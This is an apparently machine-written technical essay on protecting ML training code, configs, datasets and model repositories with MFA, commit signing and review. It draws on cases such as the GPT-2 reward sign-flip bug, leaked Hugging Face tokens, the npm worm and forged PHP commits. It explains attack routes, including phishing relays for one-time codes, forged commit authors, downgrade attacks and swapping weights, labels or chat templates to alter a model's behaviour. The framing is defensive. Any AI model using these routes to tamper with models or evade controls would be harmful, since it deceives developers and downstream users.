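# Multi-factor authentication, signed commits and two-person review for changes to machine learning code and configuration

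## What the three controls protect in machine learning work

A machine learning model's behaviour depends on many files that people edit by hand, including its training code, the settings for that code, the lists of data it learns from, and the instructions an operator places before every conversation. Software teams protect files like these with three controls. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a person to prove their identity in two ways before they can access an account. A signed commit ties a recorded change to a cryptographic key. Two-person review blocks a change until at least two trusted people approve it. All three come from general software engineering, where an edit changes what a program does more or less directly. In machine learning, an edit often acts through a training run, which can turn a very small edit into a large change in behaviour.

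OpenAI met an early instance in 2019, while tuning a version of its language model GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, wanted the model to continue passages from books in a positive and happy tone. Human labelers chose the best of four continuations. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and score) then pushed GPT-2 towards text that the reward model scored highly. Training maximised this quantity:

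R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here x is the passage, y the continuation, r the reward model's score, ρ the original model and π the model in training. The second term penalizes π for moving away from ρ. Its average is β times the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. This penalty keeps the text readable as the score rises.

Then a refactor, a rewriting of code that should leave its behaviour unchanged, reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the model sought negative sentiment while still writing fluent English. Possibly the first reversal negated the whole of R, which rewarded drift, and the second made drift a penalty again. The labelers had been told to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, so under the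 reversed reward such text scored best, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. OpenAI's post *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (19 September 2019) gives the same account and proposes the same remedy, which is to let any labeler stop a bad run, just as any worker at Toyota can halt the assembly line by pulling the Andon cord.

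The three controls apply before an edit reaches a run, whereas an Andon cord works once the run is under way. How much the controls protect depends on which files go through them.

### The files that decide behaviour

Training and tuning artefacts are the code, configuration, data references, reward definitions, prompts and checkpoints that determine how a model behaves. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights, often with other training state. Some of these artefacts are usually in version control, but others are often stored elsewhere. Version control is a system that records each change to a set of files and lets people return to earlier versions.

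| Artefact | What it decides | Usual place |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | How the program computes rewards and updates weights | Version control |
| Configuration, including reward weights | Learning rate, length of training, balance between goals | Version control |
| Prompts | Standing instructions to the finished model | Usually version control, sometimes a database or web console |
| Data references | Which dataset a run reads | Version control, inside the configuration |
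| Datasets | What the model learns from | File or cloud storage |
| Checkpoints | The weights that a run starts from or produces | Storage or a model registry |
| Command-line overrides | Last-minute replacements for settings in the configuration | A job log, if anywhere |
| Notebooks | Exploratory code, run piece by piece | A personal machine or shared workspace |

The split is partly due to size. At four bytes for each parameter, one copy of the 2019 model's weights takes up about three gigabytes, so no reviewer can read the difference between two versions line by line. Developers have built separate tools to fill this gap. *Asset Management in Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of experiment-tracking software, mentions model registries, dataset managers, hyper-parameter managers and databases of experiment records as specialised products. *Secure code development for AI Systems*, a teaching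 chapter for engineers who work with personal data, points readers to DVC, which tracks datasets and models alongside the code.

Each additional store has its own permissions, and a rule on the code repository does not apply to them. If the configuration identifies a dataset only by its location, anyone who can write to that location can change what the model learns without any change appearing in the repository. If the configuration also includes a hash of the data (a short fingerprint computed from the contents), the training program can detect the change and stop before training begins.

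Overrides and notebooks stay outside the three controls because they are quick to use. A researcher who wants to try a different learning rate for an afternoon types it on the command line. This is harmless unless the model turns out well and the team keeps it, because the model then depends on a setting that never went through the controls.

The size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) calls this the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything". The paper applies it to input signals, hyper-parameters (settings chosen before training), sampling methods, data selection and nearly every other adjustment. It also estimates that a mature system may be at most 5% machine learning code, and the rest "glue" that moves data in and out of general-purpose packages. So most edits in such a repository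 look like routine changes to data handling, as the refactor of 2019 presumably did.

They advised putting configurations through a full code review, checking them into a repository, and making the difference between two models' configurations easy to see. In *The ML Test Score*, a 2017 Google rubric of 28 tests and monitoring needs, Breck, Cai and colleagues asked the same of every model specification. They warned that people are tempted to skip review to save time and to run experiments from their own private modifications. However, an engineer at the payments company Cash App reported in *Model Review* that many teams across the industry review their code but have no similar process for models, and that Cash App's own team had kept only scattered records while deploying more and more models.

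### Commits, branches and approvals

Git, the most common version control system, stores a project's history as commits, which are snapshots of its files. According to GitHub's *Commits are snapshots, not diffs* (2020), a commit holds a pointer to the full directory of files, pointers to its parent commits (the snapshots just before it), a message, and the name, email address and date for both an author and a committer. The author and committer can differ because one person may write a change and another apply it. In Git's own repository, for example, Jeff King wrote a fix for two bugs in email address handling, and the maintainer, Junio Hamano, committed it about eight hours later.

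Git names each commit by a hash of its contents, so changing a file, a date or a parent produces a new commit with a new name. The contents include the names of the commit's parents, so one commit's name fixes the entire history behind it. Reviewers normally look at the diff, which Git does not store but computes on request by comparing two snapshots and listing the lines that differ.

A branch is a line of development. Git's *Branches in a Nutshell* describes it as a movable pointer, a 41-byte file that contains the name of one commit. When someone adds a commit to the branch, the pointer moves forward. Nobody can edit an existing commit without changing its name, but the pointer can be moved to any commit. If a team trains its models from whatever the branch "main" points to, anyone with permission to move that pointer can decide what the models learn from.

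Hosting platforms such as GitHub therefore let teams set up protected branches, which people can change only under set conditions. The usual condition is a pull request, a proposal to merge the changes on one branch into another. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes the steps. A contributor creates a separate branch, commits work to it and opens the request. Colleagues then discuss the diff line by line while automated checks run, and someone merges the result. An approval is a reviewer's recorded consent to the merge.

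GitHub's *About protected branches* describes how a team can require valid signatures on every commit and a set number of approvals from people with write access. The team can also set GitHub to cancel an approval if the diff changes afterwards. Without that setting, a contributor could get one change approved and then add another. None of these rules apply to people with administrator rights unless the team turns off that exemption.

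Organisations do not weigh the controls equally. The UK Health Security Agency's house standard, *Branch protection rules*, makes a pull request with at least one approval a "must" and signed commits only a "should". Microsoft's *Branch protections rules and review requirements* treats approvals as formal controls that become part of the organisation's audit trail, so they are useful after the merge as well as before it.

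### The three controls

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires two kinds of proof at login, such as a password and a hardware key. It protects an account against someone who has obtained only one of them. It does not check the content of changes made from that account.

The signer of a commit creates a digital signature with a private key, and others check it with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone holding the private key signed that exact snapshot and its history. This is better evidence of origin than the author's name, which is plain text.

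Two-person review requires at least two trusted people, one of whom may be the author, to agree to a change before it takes effect. It is the only one of the three controls that has a second person look at the content of the change. It needs a platform that enforces it, because a custom that people can skip under deadline pressure gives weaker protection.

### One configuration change, from laptop to training run

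An invented case shows where each control acts. A team is tuning a chat model whose answers run too long. It already uses a reward of the 2019 form, and one engineer proposes to add a term for brevity:

R′(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)] + w · b(y)

The score b(y) runs from 0 for a very long answer to 1 for a very short one, and w is its weight. The engineer wants w = 0.2.

The right scale for w depends on the scale of r. Ziegler and colleagues normalised their reward model to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the original model's outputs, and this team does the same. With w = 0.2, the shortest possible answer therefore gains only a fifth of a standard deviation of the learned reward over the longest. With w = 2.0 it gains two standard deviations, so a curt, useless answer can score higher than a good one. With w = −0.2, the model is rewarded for rambling. A misplaced decimal point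 is enough to change 0.2 to 2.0, and a stray minus sign to change it to −0.2, and either error would appear in the diff as one changed line.

The engineer creates a branch on her laptop, changes `brevity_weight` in the configuration file from 0.0 to 0.2, and commits the change. If she signs her commits, the signature is created at this step, before the change leaves her laptop.

Next she pushes the branch, which uploads it to the hosting platform. She already completed MFA when she logged in to the platform and set up the credential that her laptop uses. The push itself usually authenticates with a stored key or an access token, a string that lets a program act for an account without a new login.

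She opens a pull request, and automated tests confirm that the file parses and that a short trial run finishes. These tests would also pass if the weight were 2.0. In the two-person review, a colleague reads the diff, asks where 0.2 came from, looks at the scale of the other terms and approves. The platform then verifies that the change has the approval and valid signature required by the branch's rules, and moves "main" to a commit that contains the new weight.

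Finally, a launcher program with its own credentials reads the code and configuration from "main", fetches the dataset and starting checkpoint from storage, and starts the training run on a cluster. None of the three controls automatically covers this step. The team can build the launcher to accept only commits from the protected branch and to log every setting it uses. Without these measures, the engineer or anyone else with access to the cluster can start the same job with `--brevity_weight=2.0` on the command line, and the model will train with that value even though the signed, approved value in the repository is 0.2.

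### Five sources of bad changes

The weight of 2.0 could reach the training run in several ways, which differ in who is at fault and what the records show afterwards.

An outsider with a stolen account uses an engineer's password, session or access token to act as her on the platform, which attributes everything the outsider does to her.

Anyone who can get a commit into a repository can make it look like someone else's, without access to that person's account. Git takes the author's name and email address from settings on the machine where the commit is made, and whoever controls that machine can enter any name.

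An insider misuses legitimate access, so their logins and keys are genuine. The insider may be the engineer who makes a change, the colleague who approves it, or an administrator who can suspend the rules.

Compromised automation means that an attacker controls a program around the repository and can alter what it builds or runs after people have finished reviewing the change. One such program is build automation, which uses its own credentials to test, package and publish code when a change arrives. The launcher in the invented case works in much the same way.

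An engineer can type 2.0 instead of 0.2 and miss the error because she sees what she expects to see. Honest mistakes like this can be very costly even without an attacker. Sculley and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, whose system lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly. The reversed reward of 2019 was also an honest mistake, which OpenAI's researchers described as a bug from one of their own refactors.

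## Exposed Hugging Face access tokens and the reach of multi-factor authentication

If an engineer leaves an access token in public code, an outsider can use it to act under her account without knowing her password. In November 2023 the security company Lasso searched public code for access tokens to Hugging Face, a platform that then hosted more than 500,000 models and 250,000 datasets. Lanyado (2023) reports in *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed* that 1,681 of the tokens Lasso found still worked.

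Hugging Face tokens follow a recognisable pattern, and Lasso searched for it in public code on GitHub and Hugging Face. GitHub showed only the first 100 of about 2,400 results, so the researchers ran many narrower searches, each for tokens beginning with a different pair of letters. They then sent each token to "whoami", a Hugging Face function that returns the owner's name, email address, organisations and permissions.

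The tokens gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft, Google and VMware. Tokens from 655 users had write as well as read permission, and 77 of those gave write access to an organisation's repositories. Lasso gained full access to the organisations behind Llama 2 (Meta), Bloom (BigScience Workshop) and Pythia (EleutherAI), whose models had millions of downloads. To prove it had this access, Lasso created a model repository called "test" inside Meta's organisation. It could also write to 14 widely used datasets and read more than ten thousand private models.

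All these counts come from Lasso, and press reports such as SecurityWeek's repeated them. Lanyado describes no change to an existing model and no misuse by anyone else, so the case shows only that an attack was possible. Just 77 of the valid tokens, under 5%, were dangerous, but one was enough to put an organisation at risk.

Lasso told the owners, and many of them, including Meta, Google and Microsoft, revoked their tokens and removed them from public code the same day. Removing the tokens without revoking them would have achieved little, because Git keeps every earlier snapshot and readers can still find a deleted token in the repository's history.

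### What a write token can change

A model repository on Hugging Face holds the weights and the smaller files needed to run them. Someone with a write token can push new versions of any of these files. A program that loads a model by name normally fetches the latest commit on "main", so users receive a replaced file under the organisation's name at their next download. Users who have pinned their program to a specific commit hash keep the old files.

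An attacker could replace the weights with a copy that had received extra training. A smaller edit, such as adding a standing instruction to the chat template, might also work. Many repositories include this text file, which determines how a program wraps a user's message before the model receives it. An attacker with write access to a dataset could change what other people's models learn from it.

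A review rule on the team's GitHub repository does not cover these uploads, and the history on Hugging Face would record them under the token owner's name.

### One-time codes and passkeys

MFA protects the login, and its methods differ in what they ask the user to prove. The commonest is a six-digit code from an app on a phone. When the engineer sets it up, the site gives the app a secret K, usually through a QR code, and keeps a copy. From then on both sides can calculate the same code without any contact:

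T = ⌊seconds since 1 January 1970 / 30⌋

H = HMAC-SHA-1(K, T)

code = truncate(H) mod 1,000,000

T is a counter that goes up by one every 30 seconds. HMAC-SHA-1 is a keyed hash that mixes K and T into 20 bytes that nobody can predict without K. To shorten them, the app reads the last four bits as a number from 0 to 15, takes four bytes starting at that position and drops the first bit. The code is the last six decimal digits of the result. For example, if the result is 1,357,872,921, the engineer types 872921. The site does the same calculation and compares the codes, usually allowing for a clock that runs slightly fast or slow.

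However, the calculation does not depend on where the engineer types the code. Suppose an email leads her to a copy of GitHub's login page at "github-login.example". She enters her password, and the attacker's program immediately enters it on the real site. GitHub prompts for a code, the fake page prompts her for the same code, and the program passes it on within the 30 seconds. Because the password and code are both correct, GitHub opens a session for the attacker. The same relay works on codes sent by text message.

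Hardware keys and passkeys replace the shared secret with a pair of cryptographic keys. Her device creates a private key for one site only and gives the site the matching public key. The private key can stay in a laptop or phone, in a separate security key or in a password manager, as GitLab's *Passwordless authentication with passkeys* sets out. To log her in, the site sends a challenge, which is a long random number that it uses once. The device answers with

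signature = Sign(private key, A ‖ SHA-256(C))

where ‖ means "followed by". A contains a hash of the site's domain, and C contains the challenge and the address of the page that is open in the browser. The browser fills in that address, so the engineer cannot get it wrong. The site checks the signature with the public key, then checks that the challenge is the one it sent and that the address is its own.

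The fake page can forward GitHub's challenge, but the browser will look for a passkey that belongs to "github-login.example" and find none. Even if the device did sign, the signed data would contain the fake page's address, and GitHub would reject it. This protects her even if she does not notice that the page is fake. A passkey can also replace the password, because GitHub (2023) counts the device as one factor and the fingerprint, face or PIN that unlocks it as another.

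The protection has gaps. If her account still accepts codes as a fallback, the fake page can display a false error saying that passkeys are unavailable and prompt her for a code. After any successful login, the browser also stores a session cookie, which the site accepts in place of a new login. Malware on her laptop can copy it, however strong the login was.

### How much MFA reduces account compromise

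The best-known estimate comes from Microsoft. *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023) examines business accounts on Azure Active Directory, the company's login service for organisations, from 22 April to 22 September 2022. Nobody knows how many such accounts attackers take over, because many victims change their password without reporting the compromise. The researchers therefore estimated the total from accounts with suspicious activity that specialists had reviewed by hand, using a method that epidemiologists apply to under-reported behaviour. If the specialists confirmed N compromises, and a random sample suggests that these are a share π of all compromises, the total is about N/π.

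| | Confirmed by reviewers | Estimated total | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts with MFA | 1,525 | 59,414 | 0.0079% |
| Accounts without MFA | 15,195 | 7,085,925 | 1.0071% |

The reduction in risk is 1 − 0.0079/1.0071, or 99.22%. Much of that figure depends on the scaling, because each confirmed compromise stands for about 39 others in the MFA group and about 466 in the group without MFA, while the confirmed counts differ only tenfold. The comparison is also observational, and organisations that turn on MFA probably take other precautions too, so the study cannot separate the effect of MFA from the effect of those precautions.

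In a second analysis, which avoids the scaling, Meyer and colleagues examined 128,000 accounts with leaked passwords. Of these, 7,861 had MFA and attackers had demonstrably tried the password. MFA stopped the attackers in 98.56% of these cases, so about 113 accounts were compromised. Text messages failed in 1.66% of cases, codes from Microsoft's Authenticator app in 0.99% and approval notifications in the same app in 0.97%. The paper gives no figure for hardware keys or passkeys.

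These are good results against attackers who already have a password, but an engineer with write access to a popular model is likely to face more determined attackers. Meyer and colleagues cite a 2019 Google study of consumer accounts in which login challenges and MFA stopped 100% of automated attacks, 96% of bulk phishing and 76% of targeted attacks. The figure for targeted attacks is probably the most relevant to a model developer, although the two studies measured different things and neither looked at developers.

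GitHub's data on developers cover only MFA adoption. In March 2023, GitHub began requiring code contributors to turn on MFA, which it calls two-factor authentication (2FA). It enrolled them in groups and gave each group 45 days to comply, according to GitHub's *Requiring two-factor authentication in your organization*. GitHub's *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (2024) reports that nearly 95% of the contributors who received the requirement in 2023 complied. Adoption among all active contributors, including people who only comment, rose by 54%. The share of text messages as a second factor fell by almost a quarter, and users registered nearly 1.4 million passkeys in under a year.

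Support requests about MFA fell by a third under GitHub's mandate, which counters the objection that compulsory MFA would lock developers out and overwhelm the help desk. GitHub published no count of stolen accounts, so it is unknown whether the mandate reduced them. Users also became 47% more likely to set up two or more methods, which protects them from being locked out, but someone who adds a passkey and keeps the code app can still be tricked into entering a code on a fake login page.

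### Why a token needs no second factor

The exposed tokens Lasso found would have worked even if every owner had used a passkey. Hugging Face checks the second factor when an engineer logs in to create a token, but not when a program uses the token. According to Hugging Face's *User access tokens*, a token can be used "in place of a password" with Git. The server looks up the token's owner and permissions and carries out the request, but it cannot distinguish the engineer's program from a stranger's.

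A September 2025 version of Hugging Face's *Two-Factor Authentication (2FA)* describes prompts for a one-time code at every login and every 30 days. These prompts appear in the browser and do not affect access tokens. According to the same page, users who have lost both their password and their second factor can use a personal access token to prove their identity to the support team. A leaked token might therefore help an attacker take over the account itself, unless support staff also ask for other proof.

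Platforms accept access tokens without a second factor because automated jobs, such as a training run that uploads a checkpoint overnight, have nobody present to touch a security key. The team could store the secret for one-time codes with the job, but whoever stole the token would probably find the secret in the same place. The remedies therefore limit what a stolen token can do or require a person to act at the critical step.

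The simplest way to limit the damage from an exposed token is to narrow its scope. A general "write" token on Hugging Face covers every repository that its owner can write to, including those of the owner's organisations. A fine-grained token covers only the resources that the owner selects. People who only wanted to download a model did not need a token that could change one, and since July 2026 Hugging Face's *Fine-Grained Token Presets* (2026) have made narrow tokens quicker to create, with options such as "Read-Only" and "Inference". Narrowing the scope helps less when a job has to upload new weights, because its token must be able to write to the repository that an attacker would want to change.

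### The npm takeovers of 2025 and the new publishing rules

The other remedies were tried on the largest scale at npm, GitHub's registry for JavaScript packages. GitHub's *Raising the bar for software security* (2022) states that by December 2022 npm required MFA from maintainers of packages with more than a million weekly downloads or more than 500 dependents. In 2025 attackers still took over maintainers' accounts and published malicious versions of trusted packages.

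The worst case was a worm called Shai-Hulud, which became known on 14 September 2025. According to GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*, the worm entered through compromised maintainer accounts and added scripts that ran when a developer installed a package. The scripts stole npm tokens and other secrets, and the worm could spread by copying itself. GitHub removed more than 500 packages. It did not say how each account was compromised, but in *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* (2026) it wrote that such attacks frequently begin with a phishing campaign against maintainers.

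GitHub's September 2025 plan for npm addressed both phishing and stolen tokens. npm would counter phishing by moving users from one-time codes to passkeys and hardware keys. It would reduce the risk from stolen tokens by abolishing the older "classic" tokens, cutting the lifetime of publishing tokens to seven days, and disallowing publishing with tokens by default.

A seven-day limit would have made many tokens of the kind Lasso found useless, since a token can sit in public code for months before anyone finds it. The limit does much less against a worm that uses each token as soon as it steals it. For that case GitHub recommends trusted publishing, which leaves no long-lived token to steal. In guidance for the Open Source Security Foundation, Larson explains that the build platform issues a signed statement of identity to the build job, recording the job's repository and workflow (the script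 of build steps). The registry checks the signature, compares the details with those the maintainer registered in advance, and returns a short-lived token with a narrow purpose.

PyPI, the registry for Python packages, introduced trusted publishing in April 2023, and npm followed in July 2025. Hugging Face's *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026) announced on 8 June 2026 that build jobs could upload models this way, without a stored secret. PyPI's *Security model* advises maintainers to treat a trusted publisher as if it were a token, because anyone who can trigger its workflow can publish. Attackers target such workflows, so the credentials that build automation holds also need protection.

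Since May 2026, npm has offered staged publishing, in which an uploaded version waits until a maintainer approves it and passes MFA again. Someone with a stolen token can then upload a malicious package but cannot release it. If Hugging Face had required the same for model repositories in 2023, someone using the tokens Lasso found could have uploaded new weights to Meta's organisation, but the weights would have been held until someone at Meta approved them. GitHub launched staged publishing as an optional feature. It also requires only one person, who may approve their own upload without looking at it again, so it confirms who is releasing the change but does little to check its contents.

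Attackers can use account recovery to get around a strong second factor, so npm added a delay in June 2026. If someone changes the email address of a high-impact account or logs in with a recovery code, the account becomes read-only for 72 hours, during which the real owner can object.

Maintainers mostly accepted the direction of the 2025 plan but complained about the work it required. Socket, a security company, quoted a maintainer of Electron, a toolkit for desktop applications, who called the changes "quite annoying for so many people". Electron published more than 50 packages using one-time codes that a service sent to its build jobs, and all of those packages had to move to trusted publishing. Wesley Todd, another maintainer, objected that the plan still offered no way to use MFA inside automated builds. Staged publishing partly addresses his objection, because the build job uploads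 the package and a person approves it afterwards.

### What organisations can enforce in 2026

A team has to switch on many of these protections for its models. On GitHub, an organisation can require MFA from its members, outside collaborators and billing managers. It can also require what GitHub's *Preparing to require two-factor authentication in your organization* calls secure methods, and remove outside collaborators who rely on text messages. These secure methods include authenticator apps as well as passkeys and security keys, so an organisation that applies the stricter setting may still have engineers whose codes an attacker can relay. GitHub decided in 2025 to retire those codes on npm.

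Most of Hugging Face's controls require a paid Team or Enterprise plan. *Advanced Security* lists a requirement that all members use MFA, and *Single Sign-On (SSO)* covers logins through an organisation's own identity system. *Tokens Management* sets out a separate policy for tokens. By default, an organisation accepts every type of token, including the broad ones that Lasso found. Administrators can allow only fine-grained tokens, or also require approval for each one before it works. On the Enterprise plan, they can also permanently revoke a member's token, but only for their own organisation's resources. According to the *Changelog*, Enterprise customers have been able to create service accounts for automated jobs since 12 June 2026. These accounts belong to the organisation and accept only fine-grained tokens, so jobs no longer have to use an engineer's identity.

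Revocation has become faster since 2023, when Lasso had to write to token owners and wait for them to act. Anyone who finds a leaked Hugging Face token can now submit it to a public address, and the platform disables it everywhere at once and emails the owner. GitHub offers a similar service for its own tokens. Since June 2026, its enterprise administrators have also been able to cancel all of a user's credentials in one step. Hugging Face advised users to replace their access tokens in July 2026, after an intruder reached several credentials used by its services, though it found no evidence of tampering with public models.

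The only tokens exempt from the approval rule are fine-grained tokens that an administrator creates for the organisation. Hugging Face approves these automatically and does not notify other administrators. An attacker with one administrator's stolen session may therefore be able to create a working write token for the organisation's models without anyone else's consent.

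## Forged commits in the PHP repository and what a signature proves

On 28 March 2021 an attacker pushed two malicious commits to the source code of PHP, a programming language for websites. One was under the name of PHP's founder, Rasmus Lerdorf, and the other under the name of Nikita Popov, a leading maintainer. Both had the message "[skip-ci] Fix typo", presumably to make them look trivial, according to PHP.Watch's *git.php.net server compromised, move to GitHub, and delayed updates* (2021). The commits added a backdoor that would have let an outsider run code on any server using a copy of PHP built from them. TechSpot (2021) reported that PHP's developers found and reverted both commits before they went into production.

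Popov at first assumed that someone had taken over Lerdorf's account, so he reverted the first commit and revoked Lerdorf's access. About twelve hours after the first push, the second commit arrived under Popov's own name. He checked the logs of gitolite, which handled pushes made with SSH keys (key pairs that developers use to log in to servers). The logs contained the neighbouring commits but not the malicious ones. Popov (2021) wrote that everything pointed to a break-in on the project's own Git server. The project made GitHub its main host and required MFA from everyone with write access.

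On 6 April PHP published a post-mortem in which Popov withdrew that explanation. He had not known that the server also accepted pushes over HTTPS, which bypassed gitolite and needed only a username and password. The web server's logs showed the attacker trying three wrong usernames for Popov before finding the right one and logging in. Popov thought the project's user database might have leaked, but he had no direct evidence, and a leak would not explain why the attacker had to guess usernames. The login system ran very old code and stored passwords as little more than plain MD5 hashes, which let attackers check password guesses quickly. The project reset every password, adopted a stronger storage format and made the old Git server read-only.

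The first explanation, that the server was compromised, still appears in *Compromise of PHP’s development team self-hosted Git server*, an entry in a catalogue kept by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation.

### The author field

Popov later wrote that revoking Lerdorf's access had not made sense, because any account with access to the repository could have pushed a commit under Lerdorf's name. PHP's *Signing Commits*, a guide the project wrote after the attack, shows how easy this is. In its example, a developer called Mallory sets her Git name to "Alice Victim" and her email address to Alice's, makes a malicious change, and pushes it from her own account with the message "Fix typo". Everyone who downloads the repository sees Alice as the author. Git does not store who pushed a commit, so the only trace of Mallory is in the server's logs, if the server keeps any.

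*On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (Sharma and Kancherla, 2025) explains how GitHub makes a forged commit more convincing. GitHub links a commit to an account by the email address in the commit, so a forged commit shows the victim's profile. Anyone can find that email address by adding ".patch" to the URL of one of the victim's public commits. The forged commit does not appear in the attacker's or the victim's activity overview, so the victim may never learn of it.

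### What a signature covers

Git identifies every file by a hash of its contents, and every directory by a hash of the names and hashes inside it. The hash of the top directory, called the tree, therefore depends on every file in the project. Leaving out some short headers, a signed commit works like this:

P = tree hash ‖ parent names ‖ author ‖ committer ‖ dates ‖ message

s = Sign(private key, P)

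commit name = SHA-1(P with s inserted)

SHA-1 is the hash function Git has traditionally used. The signature covers the files indirectly, through the tree hash. If someone changes `brevity_weight` from 0.2 to 2.0 after the engineer has signed, the file's hash changes, which changes the tree hash and then P, so s no longer matches.

The signature also protects the commit's history, but it does not identify who made the earlier commits. If Lerdorf had signed a new commit on top of the forged ones, his signature would have protected them from alteration without showing that they were forged.

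The scheme is no more secure than its hash function. Researchers can construct two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, so an attacker might get a harmless file signed and then substitute a harmful one. Courtès (2022), who designed secure updates for the GNU Guix software distribution, reports that Git relies on code that detects such files and that the Git project plans to move to another hash function. Bitcoin Core developers add a SHA-512 hash of the tree to the message of each commit they sign.

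Git keeps the branch pointer outside the signed data, so someone who controls the server can move "main" back to an older commit whose signature is still valid. Courtès calls this a downgrade attack. In the brevity example, the launcher might then train with the old weight of 0.0, and every signature would still verify. To counter downgrade attacks, Guix by default refuses any update that does not descend from the version the user already has, but it cannot detect a server that is withholding a newer version.

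### GPG, SSH and Sigstore

Git users have long signed commits with GPG, a general encryption program. PHP's guide to setting it up has seven steps. GPG users can sign one another's keys to vouch for the owners' identities, which forms a "web of trust". Since version 2.34, released in November 2021, Git has also accepted SSH keys, which many developers already have.

Sigstore, a newer system, avoids long-lived keys. *An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security* (Kalu, Singla and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps. The developer logs in with an identity provider, such as GitHub, and receives a temporary key that is tied to that identity and used for one signature. Anyone who checks the signature must also check that the key belonged to the expected identity. The developer has no key file to lose, but whoever takes over her login can sign as her, so the signature's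 reliability depends on the strength of her MFA.

GitHub accepts GPG, SSH and S/MIME keys (S/MIME is a certificate system common in company email). It marks a commit "Verified" if the signature is valid and the key belongs to the committer's account. Unsigned commits normally have no label, so a forgery looks like any other unsigned commit. Since April 2021, users have been able to turn on vigilant mode, which marks unsigned commits in their name "Unverified".

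GitHub's "Verified" label can mislead readers about who wrote a commit, because only the committer signs it. According to Sharma and Kancherla, Mallory can sign a commit with her own key and name Alice as its author. GitHub marks this commit "Partially Verified" if Alice uses vigilant mode and "Verified" if she doesn't.

### Squashed and merged commits

The way a platform merges a pull request determines whose signature ends up on "main". An ordinary merge keeps the contributor's commits and their signatures, and adds a new commit that joins the two branches. A squash combines the contributor's commits into one new commit. Its contents differ from those of each original, so none of the original signatures are valid for it. When someone makes a commit through GitHub's website, GitHub signs it with its own key.

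In 2021 GitHub did not let people squash another person's pull request into a branch that required signatures. A PHP developer quoted this rule in the discussion of Popov's announcement, and others expected that they would have to download such pull requests, squash them locally and sign the result.

GitHub's own signatures probably account for most "Verified" labels. Sharma and Kancherla collected 869,437 commits from 60 popular repositories, of which 289,308 had valid signatures. About 87% of these signed commits were made by bots or on GitHub's website, and the other 38,586 were not. In the repository of Redis, a database, 2,784 of 3,096 commits had valid signatures, but developers had made only one of these outside the website.

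A signature by GitHub is still useful evidence because it shows that GitHub created the commit, normally at the request of a logged-in user, but it adds no proof beyond that login. It also doesn't protect against an attacker who controls GitHub's servers, because they could alter the change before GitHub signs it.

### Lists of authorised signers

Mallory can also create a key and sign with it under her own name. Her signature will be mathematically valid, so a check must also establish whether she is allowed to sign. Courtès solved this problem for Guix, which distributes more than 20,000 software packages as source code in a Git repository. Users fetch the latest commits when they update their software, and an attacker who controls the server could add malicious ones.

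Guix keeps a list of authorised keys in a file in the repository, `.guix-authorizations`, and applies one rule. If L(p) is the list in commit p, then

c is authentic ⇔ the key that signed c is in L(p) for every parent p of c

Suppose commit A lists only Alice's key. Alice signs commit B, which adds Bob's key to the list. Bob can then sign commit C because its parent, B, lists his key. If Mallory adds her own key in a commit and signs it with that key, Guix rejects the commit because the parent's list does not include her key. If Guix used the list in the new commit instead, she could authorise herself.

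The rule needs a trusted starting point because the first commit has no parent to check. Guix's installer therefore includes the name of an "introductory" commit and the fingerprint of the key that signed it. Any copy of the repository contains everything else the check requires, so users can run the check offline.

Guix began enforcing the rule in June 2020, and by 2022 more than 32,000 commits had followed it. A developer once mistakenly signed a commit with an unauthorised key. Everyone who tried to update saw an error, and the project removed the commit within minutes. The check handles 600 to 700 commits a second on a laptop, so a monthly update takes two or three seconds longer.

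The rule is hard to follow with pull requests. Merging a branch from an unlisted contributor breaks it unless the maintainer rewrites and signs the commits on her own machine instead of clicking "merge" on the website. Guix accepts this restriction because its contributors send patches by email. A machine learning team that merges on GitHub would have to change its workflow.

GitHub combines two other lists, the accounts with write access and the keys that each account has registered. An intruder who takes over an engineer's account can register a new key, and GitHub will treat it as the engineer's. The intruder would need a key already on the list to add another under the Guix rule. Courtès also released a command that applies the rule to any Git repository, so a team could have its launcher run the check before each training job.

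### Binding a dataset or checkpoint to a commit

Suppose that the brevity team's signed configuration identifies its dataset only by location:

```
brevity_weight: 0.2
dataset: storage/preferences/latest.jsonl
```

Someone with write access to that storage could swap the preferred and rejected answers in the file, and the signature would still be valid. The engineer therefore adds the file's SHA-256 hash:

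```
dataset_sha256: 5d1c...e07a
```

This line extends the signature to every byte of the dataset. To change one label without detection, an attacker needs either an authorised signature on a new commit or a second file with the same SHA-256 hash, and nobody knows how to produce such a file.

The launcher has to enforce the match. It should copy the dataset to a disk that the attacker cannot write to, hash the copy, compare the result with the hash in the configuration, and train only from that copy. If it hashes the file in shared storage and later reads it again for training, an attacker can replace the file in between. At one gigabyte a second, hashing a terabyte takes about 17 minutes, which is short compared with most large training runs. If the dataset has many files, the engineer can commit a manifest that lists each file's hash. The launcher can check a starting checkpoint in the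 same way.

Each Guix package definition likewise contains a web address and a hash for outside source code, and the developer who writes the definition is responsible for checking that the source is genuine. The brevity team's engineer has the same responsibility for her dataset, because the hash fixes whatever version she had when she computed it. If someone had already altered the labels, her signature would cover the altered dataset.

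The commit that starts a run cannot contain the hash of the checkpoint that the run will produce. Instead, when the run ends, the launcher can write a record containing the hashes of the commit, the dataset and the new checkpoint, and sign it with its own key. This record is only as trustworthy as the launcher, because anyone who controls the launcher can sign a false record.

### Signing the model files

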